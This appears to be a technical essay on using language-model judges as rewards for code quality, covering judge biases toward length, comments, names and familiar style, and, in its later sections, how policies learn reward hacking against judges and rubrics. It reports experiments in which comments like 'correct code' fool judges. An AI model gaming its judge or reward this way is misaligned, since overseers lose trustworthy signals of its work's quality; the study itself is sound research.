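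High correlations are also easier to achieve when the code ranges widely from bad to good. Kadam's sample came from four models of very different strength, each using eight to eleven ways of generating code. Much of CoReEval's material consists of short fragments from working projects, which differ less in quality.

Kadam's human raters also had a description of each score. CoReEval's prompts named the criteria but defined only the ends of the scale, 0 for unreadable and 20 for highly readable. Its disappointing result with criteria therefore shows that naming them isn't enough, but doesn't show that rubrics that describe each score fail.

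Finally, the studies used different kinds of raters. CoReEval relied heavily on students, while Kadam's engineers worked for the same company and had probably picked up similar habits. The JetBrains survey suggests that this alone could raise agreement considerably.

We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because they all changed at once. Running Opus 5.5 on CoReEval's 656 pieces of code would separate the judge's effect from the others. If its agreement with the human ratings were also near zero on Python, the high agreement in Kadam's study would have to come from the code, the rubric or the raters. The code and human ratings already exist, so this test would cost far less than a training run.

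### Fitting a judge to one company

If developers agree mainly with their own colleagues, a company could build a judge around its own developers' standards. Meta did something close to this for code review. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two models, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B. The first reads a proposed change and lists possible quality problems. In one example, it flagged a change that put the same logic for fetching ranking settings into two files. The second scores each problem from 0 to 10 for validity, and software discards those that score low or break handwritten rules.

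To train the first model, the researchers started with about 6,000 changes that Meta's developers had reviewed. Many of the reviewers' comments were vague or unhelpful, so another language model graded them, which reduced the set to 5,000 changes. The resulting standard therefore depended on a language model's judgment of what makes a good review, as well as on the reviews by experienced engineers.

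A judge then scored several generated reviews of each change, and the researchers used the differences in score to form 8,400 pairs for DPO. They had considered using people for this step, but developers were reluctant to compare two reviews of the same change. They also found that off-the-shelf open models were worse judges than a model they had trained on developer feedback. Licence terms prevented them from training on the judgements of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

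More than 5,000 engineers at Meta received the system, and its helpfulness rate stayed at about 60% from week to week. That is decent for a reviewing tool, whose users can ignore a bad comment, but it would be less reassuring for a reward, since every score affects training. The rate also covers only the comments left after filtering. It excludes problems the system missed, which would count as passes if the same models were grading code against a rubric.

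Wong and colleagues trained models to write reviews and did not use the scores to train a model that writes code. Their work is still the best evidence that local feedback can improve a general-purpose judge. It also implies that the improved judge would reflect Meta's standards, which developers at another company might not share.

### Telling similar solutions apart

GRPO compares programs that the same policy wrote for one task, and those that pass the gate may be very similar. A judge's average correlation with expert developers over a varied sample is a poor guide to how it performs on such a group.

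The effect can be estimated with the earlier model of a judge's score, j = q + e, where q is the expert's score and e is the judge's error. If the typical error stays the same size while the real differences in quality shrink, the judge's agreement would fall from the 0.72 in Kadam's calibration as follows.

| Spread of quality, compared with the calibration sample | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
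|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.72 | 76% |
| Half | 0.46 | 65% |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 58% |

If the spread were a quarter as large, a current judge would do no better than the older models did on CoReEval's Java code. The assumption may be too pessimistic, because a judge comparing two attempts at the same task might make the same error on both, and the errors would cancel out. It may also be too optimistic if developers themselves tend to disagree about small differences.

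Kadam's results contain a hint of the problem, because the judge found a difference between two techniques that human ratings did not confirm. The first technique had a model revise its code until an analyzer found fewer faults. The second generated four programs and kept the one with the fewest findings. Opus 5.5 scored the revised code lower than the second technique's code for all four models tested, by an average of about a third of a point. The human ratings put every technique within 0.19 points of the second, and none of those differences exceeded the margin of error. The judge may have been right, since it scored far more outputs than the people did, but a reward based on its scores would have favored the second technique either way.

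Coarse scores are another difficulty. When Opus 5.5 judged its own best-of-four programs, the average score was 4.73 out of 5. If the judge gave whole-number scores, at least 73% of those programs must have received a 5, and two chosen at random would both have a 5 more than half the time. A policy that already writes decent code would get almost no information from such a judge.

*Themis* tests reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs, giving a model a point each time it prefers the better program. The researchers tested more than 50 models and found them weak at judging anything beyond correctness. They also found that models writing out a verdict can score too imprecisely to distinguish programs of similar quality. They propose instead training reward models that output a single number, using more than 350,000 pairs that cover readability and maintainability as well as correctness.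 The pairs drawn from GitHub commits are two versions of the same file, so they are more like a policy's competing attempts at a task than unrelated programs are. However, developers' changes don't always make code easier to read.

It is therefore reasonable to claim that a judge built on a current model ranks code as experts would, when the programs are short and varied and the experts are engineers with similar habits. The claim remains largely untested for several working solutions to one task. A suitable test would take groups of rollouts from a real policy, remove those that fail, and have at least three developers compare the rest in pairs without knowing the judge's choices. It would report how often the judge agrees with each developer and how often the developers agree with one another on the same pairs.

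A low score on that test wouldn't necessarily rule out using the judge for training. A judge that orders 58% of pairs correctly still favours the better program more often than not, and over thousands of groups its mistakes largely cancel, provided they are unrelated to anything the policy can control. Learning would be slower, since the judge's margin over guessing is 8 points instead of 26.

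## Biases toward length, polish and familiar idioms

A judge's random mistakes slow training down, but a bias pushes it in a particular direction. A judge is biased toward a feature such as length if it keeps giving higher scores to code with more of that feature, even when experts rate the two versions equal. In the earlier formula for a judge's score, j = q + e (quality plus error), the error has two parts:

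e = b + n.

Here b is the bias, which depends on features of the code, and n is random error. Averaging over repeated calls and thousands of training tasks cancels most of n but doesn't reduce b, because the judge gives the same feature the same bonus every time.

Measuring b requires pairs of programs that experts have rated equal, and few experiments include any. It is easier to change one feature and record the change in score, but this measures sensitivity, which is often desirable. For example, a judge should lower its readability score when someone replaces clear names with nonsense.

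### How a tie lets a small bias decide

Suppose the policy writes a 20-line and a 35-line solution to the same task. Both work, and experts rate them equally. The judge gives the shorter one 3.8 out of 5 and the longer one 4.1. GRPO subtracts the average, 3.95, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.15. The shorter solution gets an advantage of −1 and the longer one +1, so the whole training signal comes from the judge's bias.

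Scores of 3.80 and 3.81 would have produced the same advantages, because only the order matters in a group of two. If experts had rated the shorter solution half a point better, the judge would have given it 4.3, which would have reversed the advantages. So in a pair, this bias changes the outcome only when the two solutions are tied or the shorter one is better by less than 0.3 points.

In larger groups, the bias has some effect even when one solution is clearly better. The table shows four solutions scored with the same bias of 0.02 points per line.

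| Lines | Score if all four are equally good | Advantage | Score if the 20-line solution is one point better | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 | −1.34 | 4.8 | +1.70 |
| 25 | 3.9 | −0.45 | 3.9 | −0.85 |
| 30 | 4.0 | +0.45 | 4.0 | −0.57 |
| 35 | 4.1 | +1.34 | 4.1 | −0.28 |

Averaging scores over repeated calls reduces the random error that partly hides a bias. Suppose each score in the two-solution example varies between calls with a standard deviation of half a point. With one call per solution, the longer solution wins about 66% of the time and has an average advantage of +0.33. With 25 calls averaged, it wins about 98% of the time and has an average advantage of +0.97. Averaging still helps when solutions differ in quality, but when they are equally good, it makes the judge favor the longer one more consistently.

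Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.15 and +0.15, so ties would count for less than real differences in quality. The bias would remain, though, and the policy would still drift toward longer code if most of its solutions were equally good.

### Longer code and longer explanations

The clearest disagreement over length between judges and developers is about explanations of code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 500 choices that people had made between two language-model answers in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing existing code, and chatting about code. Thirteen judges then chose between the same answers. Another model marked which answer did better on criteria such as conciseness and error handling, and a regression estimated how much each criterion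 influenced the developers and the judges.

In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones. This was one of eight criteria on which the two groups differed significantly. The answers also differed in other ways, so the regression provides weaker evidence of bias than pairs that experts had rated equal. A policy that submits a patch also doesn't write a chat reply, and the closest equivalents to these explanations in its output are comments and documentation.

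For the code itself, judges did not consistently favour the longer version. One completion task was to count how many days in a row a stock's price had stayed at or below its current level. The developer chose a version that handled the first day as a separate case. Of the eight judges that gave the same answer whichever version came first, five chose a more minimal loop. Across the completion and editing tasks, judges generally gave explicit, clear code less weight than developers did.

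A preference for long explanations is not always a mistake. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), students tended to give short explanations low ratings, even accurate ones that a teacher might have liked. The preference can also come from the rubric instead of the judge. In their principles for code explanations, Weyssow and colleagues ask for "exhaustive" and "comprehensive" ones. A judge that favors length under those principles is following its instructions, so the remedy is to change the wording.

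Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made code longer without changing what it did. For each of five languages, they took 200 correct and 200 incorrect human-written solutions to beginner programming contests and removed the comments. They inserted functions that the program never called and asked judges whether each program was correct. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, and its figures for wrongly accepted programs are calculated from the reported accuracy.

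| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long, and the judge became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect ones. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across the six judges tested. With GPT-4o as the judge, for example, it lowered the share of correct Python programs accepted from 84.7% to 77.7%. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra length may make a judge more likely to accept a program while the irrelevant function makes the program seem less coherent, so the two effects can cancel.

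These verdicts were on correctness, which tests would determine in training with a correctness gate, so the judge's error would do no harm there. A readability judge should mark down a program full of unused functions, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

The direction of length bias also depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ordinary chat answers with padded versions. Two Gemini judges and a Llama judge preferred the padded versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). But when the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge usually chose the longer one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. A code judge also has to distinguish useful extra lines from padding, but this experiment used prose.

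Pressure toward length may also come from sources other than the judge. Kadam cites research in which GRPO itself lengthened responses, especially wrong ones, and other research in which language models trained on human preferences gained reward largely by writing more. Neither concerned code quality. But in one benchmark that Kadam cites, agents' code was already 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories.

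The obvious remedy is to subtract the bias from the score:

j′ = j − β(L − L̄).

L is the length of a solution, L̄ is the average length in its group, and β is the number of points the judge adds per line. In the example, β is 0.3/15 = 0.02. The 20-line solution is 7.5 lines below the average, so its score rises from 3.8 to 3.95, while the score of the 35-line solution falls from 4.1 to 3.95. The scores are now equal, so neither solution has an advantage.

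Estimating β takes the most work, because experts have to find pairs of solutions that are equally good but differ in length. Fitting a line to a judge's ordinary scores takes less work, but good code is sometimes longer because it includes useful things such as error handling, and the correction would penalize those too. An error in β can also distort the scores as much as the bias does. If the judge really adds only 0.01 points per line, it gives the two solutions 3.8 and 3.95. Correcting with β = 0.02 changes these to 3.95 and 3.8. GRPO would then give the shorter solution the full +1, although experts consider the two equal. Applying a β measured on one judge to another could be worse than no correction, since the second judge may prefer shorter code.

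A trainer could instead treat scores as tied when they differ by less than, say, 0.4 points. That would remove the length bonus in this pair without requiring an exact β, but it would also discard real improvements that small, which may be the only ones left late in training.

More general corrections have had mixed results. *Judging the Judges* tried several prompting and scoring strategies on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Five of the 20 combinations of judge and strategy significantly improved accuracy, but only two of these improvements remained significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Both used the same strategy, which raised accuracy by 11.5 points with Claude and 7.5 with Gemini Flash.

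### Comments, names and other signs of polish

Moon and colleagues also tested whether code can look more correct than it is. In one experiment, they added the comment "correct code" to each program. In another, they replaced every variable name with 24 random letters. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted incorrect Python programs, again calculated from reported accuracy.

| Judge | Original program | With the comment | With random names |
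|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

The comment also made judges accept more correct programs. Llama accepted 49.0% of them without the comment and 83.3% with it. Comments implying that an expert wrote the code had smaller and less consistent effects, while comments in which the author claimed to be a beginner nearly always made judges harsher. Inaccurate task descriptions reduced acceptance of correct programs the most, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance rate in Python by 24 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably better at ignoring such comments.

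The effect of random names is harder to explain. One-letter names made Gemini slightly harsher than the original names did, but names of two or more random letters made it more lenient. This leniency grew with the length of the names. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names may look sophisticated. Mistakes may also be harder for a judge to spot when names no longer reveal what each variable should contain.

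Nonsense names have the opposite effect when models judge readability. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, had nine models score 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, ten times each. They then renamed the variables and methods after vegetables and spices. Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered its score for every class, by 6% to 79%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its scores by 20% to 78%, while GPT-4o lowered its scores by at most 28% and left three unchanged. SonarQube, a widely used code analyser, reported no difference.

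Moon's experiment therefore doesn't show that a readability judge would reward random names. Both studies tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted more incorrect Java programs when they had random names but gave Java classes lower readability scores when they had vegetable names. The studies used different kinds of nonsense names, but what the judge was asked probably mattered more. A judge might be misled about whether code works and still notice that it is hard to read.

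Simões and Venson also removed all the comments from the original classes. Of the 108 average scores, 38 fell and nine rose, and most of the others stayed the same. In a third experiment, they fixed problems that SonarQube had flagged, after which 16 scores rose and 14 fell. They had no human ratings, so these results show only how sensitive the scores were to the edits. The 38 decreases would be evidence of bias if developers found the classes equally readable without comments, but if developers found them less readable, the unchanged scores would be wrong.

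Experts disagree about how heavily code should be commented. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people with software-engineering experience to compare pairs of working Python solutions, including 765 pairs that differed mainly in the amount of commenting. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one version to strongly preferring the other. For a short Fibonacci function, one expert strongly preferred extensive comments and two preferred sparse ones.

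Across the commenting pairs, two experts differed by 1.93 points on average, almost exactly the 1.94 expected if both had picked one of the six points at random. For pairs that differed in readability, the average difference was 1.49. With views this divided on comments, an average near the middle of the scale may mean that half the experts want the comments and half want them removed, rather than that everyone finds the two versions equally good.

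The models' preferences also diverged most from the experts' on commenting. Mokhova and colleagues compared the spread of ratings using a statistic that equals 0 when two distributions match. GPT-5 mini scored 0.26 on commenting and between 0.04 and 0.12 on the other three properties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on commenting and between 0.21 and 0.37 on the others. These figures don't show whether the models liked comments more or less than the experts did, because the statistic measures only the size of a mismatch.

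A model's stated preferences are a poor guide to which code it will choose. Mokhova and colleagues asked models to choose between two options, such as minimal or extensive commenting, described in words and, separately, shown as code. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. A judge may therefore favor minimal commenting when the options are described in words and still choose the heavily commented version when shown the code.

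Developers who share a codebase seem to have a clearer standard. The JetBrains survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues used a scale for explanation that ran from code that needs more information to code that is "overexplained", with the most readable code in the middle. The ten developers agreed fairly well on where programs belonged on the scale (an intraclass correlation of 0.74). By that standard, a judge that adds points for every extra comment is right only when the code needs more explanation.

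Labels in the judge's prompt can have a similar effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code unchanged and added cues to the prompt, such as a claim that one version had been refined or that an authority favoured it. The cues shifted judges toward the favoured option, which raised accuracy when that option was better and lowered it when it wasn't. An irrelevant distraction reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%, even though these tasks had a right answer, unlike most questions about readability. These results are a reason to keep labels such as "improved version" and the policy's own summary of its patch out of the judge's prompt during training.

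Software can also strip comments from the copy that the judge reads, while the tests still run on the original. This removes claims of correctness or expertise and any inaccurate description of the task. But the judge can no longer notice a missing warning, an outdated comment or a useful explanation of why the code does something strange. A policy trained this way would have no reason to write good comments and might stop writing them.

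The trainer could have the judge score the code without its comments for names and structure, then show it the full code and ask only about the comments. This roughly doubles the number of calls, but an impressive comment can then raise only the score for comments. Stripping comments leaves unused functions and strange names in place, though a linter can find many of the unused functions with very little compute.

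The newest judges in these experiments are models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kadam's study used Claude Opus 5.5 and controlled for length, but it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of comments or names. Repeating the experiments of Moon and of Simões and Venson on current models would take little work, because the changes to the code are mostly automatic or already made. A comment that says "correct code" may well have no effect on current judges, but it is less clear that their scores would match a particular team's view of how many comments are too many.

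### A judge's preference for its own style

Self-preference, which He and colleagues call egocentric bias, is a judge's tendency to favour text like its own output. They warn that judges may overrate AI-written solutions compared with human-written ones, and say that software engineering lacks thorough research on such biases. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) repeats the warning from the general literature on language models, but that literature supports the concern more for prose than for judgements of code quality.

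The earlier evidence from code is inconclusive about self-preference. In the CodeUltraFeedback experiment, GPT-4-Turbo may have scored imitations of GPT-4 highly because it favors answers like its own, or because it is a better judge and the answers were good. Kadam's comparison of a Claude judge with a GPT judge couldn't rule out that each had its own quirks.

One possible cause of self-preference is predictability. A language model tends to assign high probability to text that resembles its own output. If a judge scores probable text higher, it will favour conventional code whoever wrote it, and a second judge trained on much the same public code might do the same.

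None of the experiments on code isolates this effect. Moon's random names, at 24 letters, are about as unpredictable as names can be, yet they made judges more lenient about correctness, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. The vegetable names had the expected effect on readability scores, but developers would dislike them too. Mokhova and colleagues read 20 disagreements between experts and GPT-5 mini about which of two programs was less computationally complex. GPT-5 mini sometimes relied on other features, such as whether the code used pure Python or the NumPy library, and so chose a simple-looking but slower program. That is consistent with a bias toward familiar code, though 20 disagreements are too few to establish how common it is.

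A direct test would have the judge score working programs that experts rate equally, and record the probability that the judge's underlying model assigns to each. If the more probable programs got higher scores, predictability would be a likely cause. Including programs from several model families and from people would show whether the judge also scores its own family's programs higher than their probability alone would explain.

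GRPO cancels part of a judge's self-preference. If the judge and the policy belong to the same model family, a constant bonus that the judge adds to everything the policy writes leaves the advantages unchanged. But the rollout that looks most like the judge's own code still gets a larger bonus than the others, which pushes the policy toward the judge's style.

The bias matters more in methods that compare code from different sources. CodeUltraFeedback's preference pairs came from 14 models, so a judge could favour one model family when labelling the better answer in each pair. A judge can also favour one source when comparing a rollout with a human-written reference, or when comparing two finished models with each other at the end of a project.

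Using judges from different model families can help if their preferences differ. Suppose one judge adds 0.24 points to a padded answer and another subtracts 0.12. Their average adds only 0.06, but if the answers are otherwise tied, GRPO can still turn that into an advantage of +1, so averaging isn't enough. A stricter rule would count a difference only if both judges ranked the answers in the same order. These two judges would rank otherwise tied answers in opposite orders, so the policy would learn nothing from that pair.

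Using more than one judge at least doubles the number of calls, and the stricter rule discards comparisons in which one judge was right. A judge whose scores vary more widely will dominate a simple average unless software first puts both sets of scores on the same scale. Neither arrangement helps with a bias that the model families share. For instance, all the judges in Moon's experiments were susceptible to the "correct code" comment, so a mixed panel would probably have been misled too.

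### When a familiar pattern is the wrong one

Developers also like familiar code. One scale in the JetBrains survey ran from "basic, known code patterns" at the readable end to code that looks unfamiliar and non-standard. A judge that prefers common patterns is often right, because readers recognize them without working through each line, but it is wrong when a project's maintainers are used to different ones.

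Consider a Python project with an unusual convention for errors. Its private helper functions never raise exceptions. Each returns a value and an error message, one of which is empty, and only public functions raise. The policy has to add a public function that reads a port number from the settings. The common way to write it in Python is:

```python
def _parse_port(text):
    try:
        return int(text)
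    except ValueError:
        raise ConfigError(f"invalid port: {text}")

def read_port(settings):
    return _parse_port(settings["port"])
```

Following the project's convention, it would be:

```python
def _parse_port(text):
    try:
        return int(text), None
    except ValueError:
        return None, f"invalid port: {text}"

def read_port(settings):
    port, error = _parse_port(settings["port"])
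    if error:
        raise ConfigError(error)
    return port
```

Both versions return the same port and raise the same error with the same message, so tests of `read_port` can't distinguish them. A judge that sees only the new code has good reason to prefer the common version, which is shorter and would suit most Python projects. A maintainer of this project would probably reject it, because developers here expect a private helper to return two values, and one who later reuses `_parse_port` could easily call it incorrectly.

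Whether the judge is biased therefore depends on what it has been shown. Without the repository, choosing the common version is a reasonable guess. If the judge has been shown the other helpers and still chooses the common version, it is favoring general convention over the project's own standard. Mittal and colleagues suggest something similar for code completion, where clarity may depend on team conventions that developers consider but judges miss.

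A small experiment could test whether the judge is unaware of the convention or simply prefers common practice. The judge would score both versions twice, once with files from this project and once with files from a similar project whose helpers raise exceptions. A judge that applies local standards should reverse its ranking. The scores below are invented to show a partial success.

| Files shown to the judge | Common version | Version with two return values | Difference |
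|---|---|---|---|
| Project whose helpers raise exceptions | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Project whose helpers return an error | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |

The convention affected the judge's scores, because the judge's preference for the common version shrank by 0.4 points. But in a group containing only these two solutions, the common version would still get an advantage of +1, so the policy would learn to ignore the convention as strongly as if the judge had not been given the repository. None of the experiments on judges described above included this kind of test. It would require developers from each project to confirm which version they prefer, and it would have to cover several conventions besides error handling.

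The usual remedy is to put examples from the repository in the judge's prompt. Two or three helpers that return an error would show the judge the convention. But a person or program has to choose the examples, and old files may follow a convention that the maintainers are trying to abandon. The judge may also start rewarding any resemblance to the examples, even in unimportant details, and penalizing better solutions that look different.

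Examples also lengthen every call. If they take up 2,000 tokens and the judge makes a separate call for each of four criteria, scoring 16 rollouts requires 128,000 extra tokens per task. Caching the processed examples between calls or asking about all the criteria in one call can reduce the computation.

A few examples may not be enough. Mokhova and colleagues added two examples to their prompts, each pairing a preference stated in words with the matching code. Gemini 3 Flash then kept its choice after the two options swapped places in 67% of cases, up from 55%, but the rate hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and fell from 35% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The examples showed general preferences rather than a project's conventions, so examples from the repository may work better. Even with examples, judges that compare two versions should see each pair in both orders, which doubles the calls but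 exposes choices that depend only on position.

If maintainers already know about a convention, a written criterion takes less effort than examples and is clearer. A criterion such as "Private helpers return a value and an error message and do not raise exceptions" gives the judge something specific to check, so its grade depends less on what it treats as normal Python. The criterion covers only that convention, while examples can also show conventions that nobody thought to write down.

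## How a policy learns to exploit the judge

A policy in training can learn to produce whatever its judge overrates, so that the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. This is called reward hacking. Most of the direct evidence on how it happens with language-model judges comes from training on prose, medical and scientific questions, or mathematics. In one case the exploit was code, but the judge was checking an assistant's messages rather than the quality of a program.

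### How an exploit spreads

For a policy to learn an exploit, it must sometimes produce a flawed pattern, the judge must score that pattern above the alternatives, and training must continue long enough for the updates to make the pattern common.

Suppose 1% of a policy's programs contain a comment praising the code, and the judge scores those programs higher. When a group of rollouts includes one, that rollout gets a higher advantage than its code warrants, and the update makes such comments slightly more probable. More groups then include one, so the judge rewards these comments more often.

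The growth is slow at first and then fast. In a simplified policy whose only choice is whether to include the comment, the average update to the log-odds of including it is proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ.

Here p is the current probability of the comment and Δ is the average amount it adds to the reward. At p = 1%, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and at 50% it is 0.25, so the updates are about 25 times larger when half the programs contain the comment than when 1% do. An exploit can therefore stay rare for hundreds of updates and then quickly spread to most programs.

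None of this requires the policy to intend to deceive anyone, or even to have been told that a judge exists, because the training algorithm uses only a number for each rollout. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. The judge read each solution and decided, without an answer key, whether its final answer was right. In one solution that the judge accepted, the policy worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The solution was fluent and contained no trick aimed at the judge.

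Wang trained two small policies against several judges. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters, over 150 training steps with three judges from the same family. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Size of judge | Right answer scored above wrong | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
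|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74% | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 88.5% | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The better judges limited the damage, but even the best one did not make the policy more accurate. The judge may not be the reason, because training on the true answers didn't detectably improve this policy either. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points from training on the true answers but showed no clear gain with any judge.

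A correctness gate would have given the wrong total a reward of zero. But readability has no answer key, so a quality judge always has to grade without one, as Wang's judges did. The gate only ensures that the code works, and the judge may still be wrong about its quality.

### Judge errors and rubric omissions

A policy can exploit either the judge or the rubric. As before, let j be the judge's score and q the quality an expert would assign. Let r be the score that a perfect judge would give by applying the rubric exactly as written. Then

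j − q = (j − r) + (r − q).

The first difference comes from judge error, and the second comes from what the rubric leaves out. In the string-slicing example, a judge that mistook a private helper for the library's helper made an error that a better judge would have avoided.

For an omission, take the earlier function that adds up paid orders and apply the criteria for descriptive names and single-purpose functions. A policy could write:

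```python
def is_paid(order):
    return order.status == "paid"

def get_amount(order):
    return order.amount

def add_amount(total, amount):
    return total + amount

def paid_total(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if is_paid(order):
            total = add_amount(total, get_amount(order))
    return total
```

It could also write:

```python
def paid_total(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders if order.status == "paid")
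```

Most Python developers would probably prefer the short version, because reading the long one means looking up three other functions and learning almost nothing from them. Both versions satisfy both criteria, so a perfect judge would give them the same score. If the rubric also gave credit for splitting work into small functions, a perfect judge would score the long one higher. A better judge would not help, because the rubric has no criterion against needless functions.

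Some cases are harder to classify. If a judge credits a pointless comment under the criterion "useful comments", the judge may have misapplied the criterion, or the criterion may have been too vague to apply. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes.

### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published by Scale AI researchers in May 2026, measured both problems in medicine and science. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using a separate rubric for each question. The two runs in each domain differed only in the judge. The weak judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI.

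A reference panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore came from how the models applied the rubrics.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The two stayed close together with the strong judge.

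To see what the policy had most recently learned, the researchers also identified, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models rejected the same four, the share would be 40%.

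| Domain | Training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | 92% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent progress was therefore false by the panel's standard. The rise in the share of false credits is better evidence of hacking than its starting level, because criteria whose marks change between checks tend to be borderline, and many of the new credits would be wrong even if the policy had learned nothing. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers than the 7-billion-parameter one, but their share of false credits in medicine rose by about the same amount.

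The two policies diverged in a similar way on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The panel also makes mistakes. Against labels from medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been right. The weak judge scored about 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two judges were roughly five points apart on fixed answers, but the gap in training was far larger, as with the reward models in *SWE-RM*.

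The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted something related to what the criterion required, such as the right topic without the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

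A judge could make all three mistakes when reviewing code. It could mark "every public function has a docstring that explains its errors" as met when the docstrings exist but don't mention errors. It could credit a function with handling missing files because the function's name suggests it does. It could also accept a home-made helper in place of the library's.

### When the judge applies the rubric well

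The medical run with the strong judge also shows how a policy can exploit a rubric's omissions. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with those the same model gave before training. It preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about a point, and the answers became 2.8 times as long.

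The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 52% to 50%. However, the study did not include training on a rebalanced rubric, so the link between the weights and the decline is only a correlation.

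The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either, because its prompt required the panel to score conciseness separately and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. A prompt with more emphasis on thoroughness might have produced a smaller reversal. The wording is less likely to account for the whole result, because the answers also contained more false claims as training went on.

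With code, a correctness gate would catch many functional errors, which are the nearest equivalent of false medical claims. But tests do not check comments or documentation, so a program can pass every test with a docstring that describes the wrong behaviour, and a judge may still credit the docstring for being there. Tests don't usually limit length either, so a policy could keep adding explanations, checks and small functions after the program works.

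Code rubrics are prone to the same imbalance. All four criteria in the string-slicing example reward something that should be present, and none penalizes unnecessary code. FrontierCode is one exception, since it limits the scope of a patch. The incentive to add things is the same as in medicine, but the percentages from medicine should not be applied to code, because a medical answer can always include another fact, while most programs have a fairly definite purpose.

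### Adding a bias on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their environment, called CHERRL, used two copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model. One scored each response against a rubric. The other checked for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present:

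reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature present.

The researchers could therefore track the rubric score and the bonus separately. They tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed output format) on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy had 4 billion parameters.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. It did not learn to add blessings in instruction following or to use the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because it so rarely produced them in those settings.

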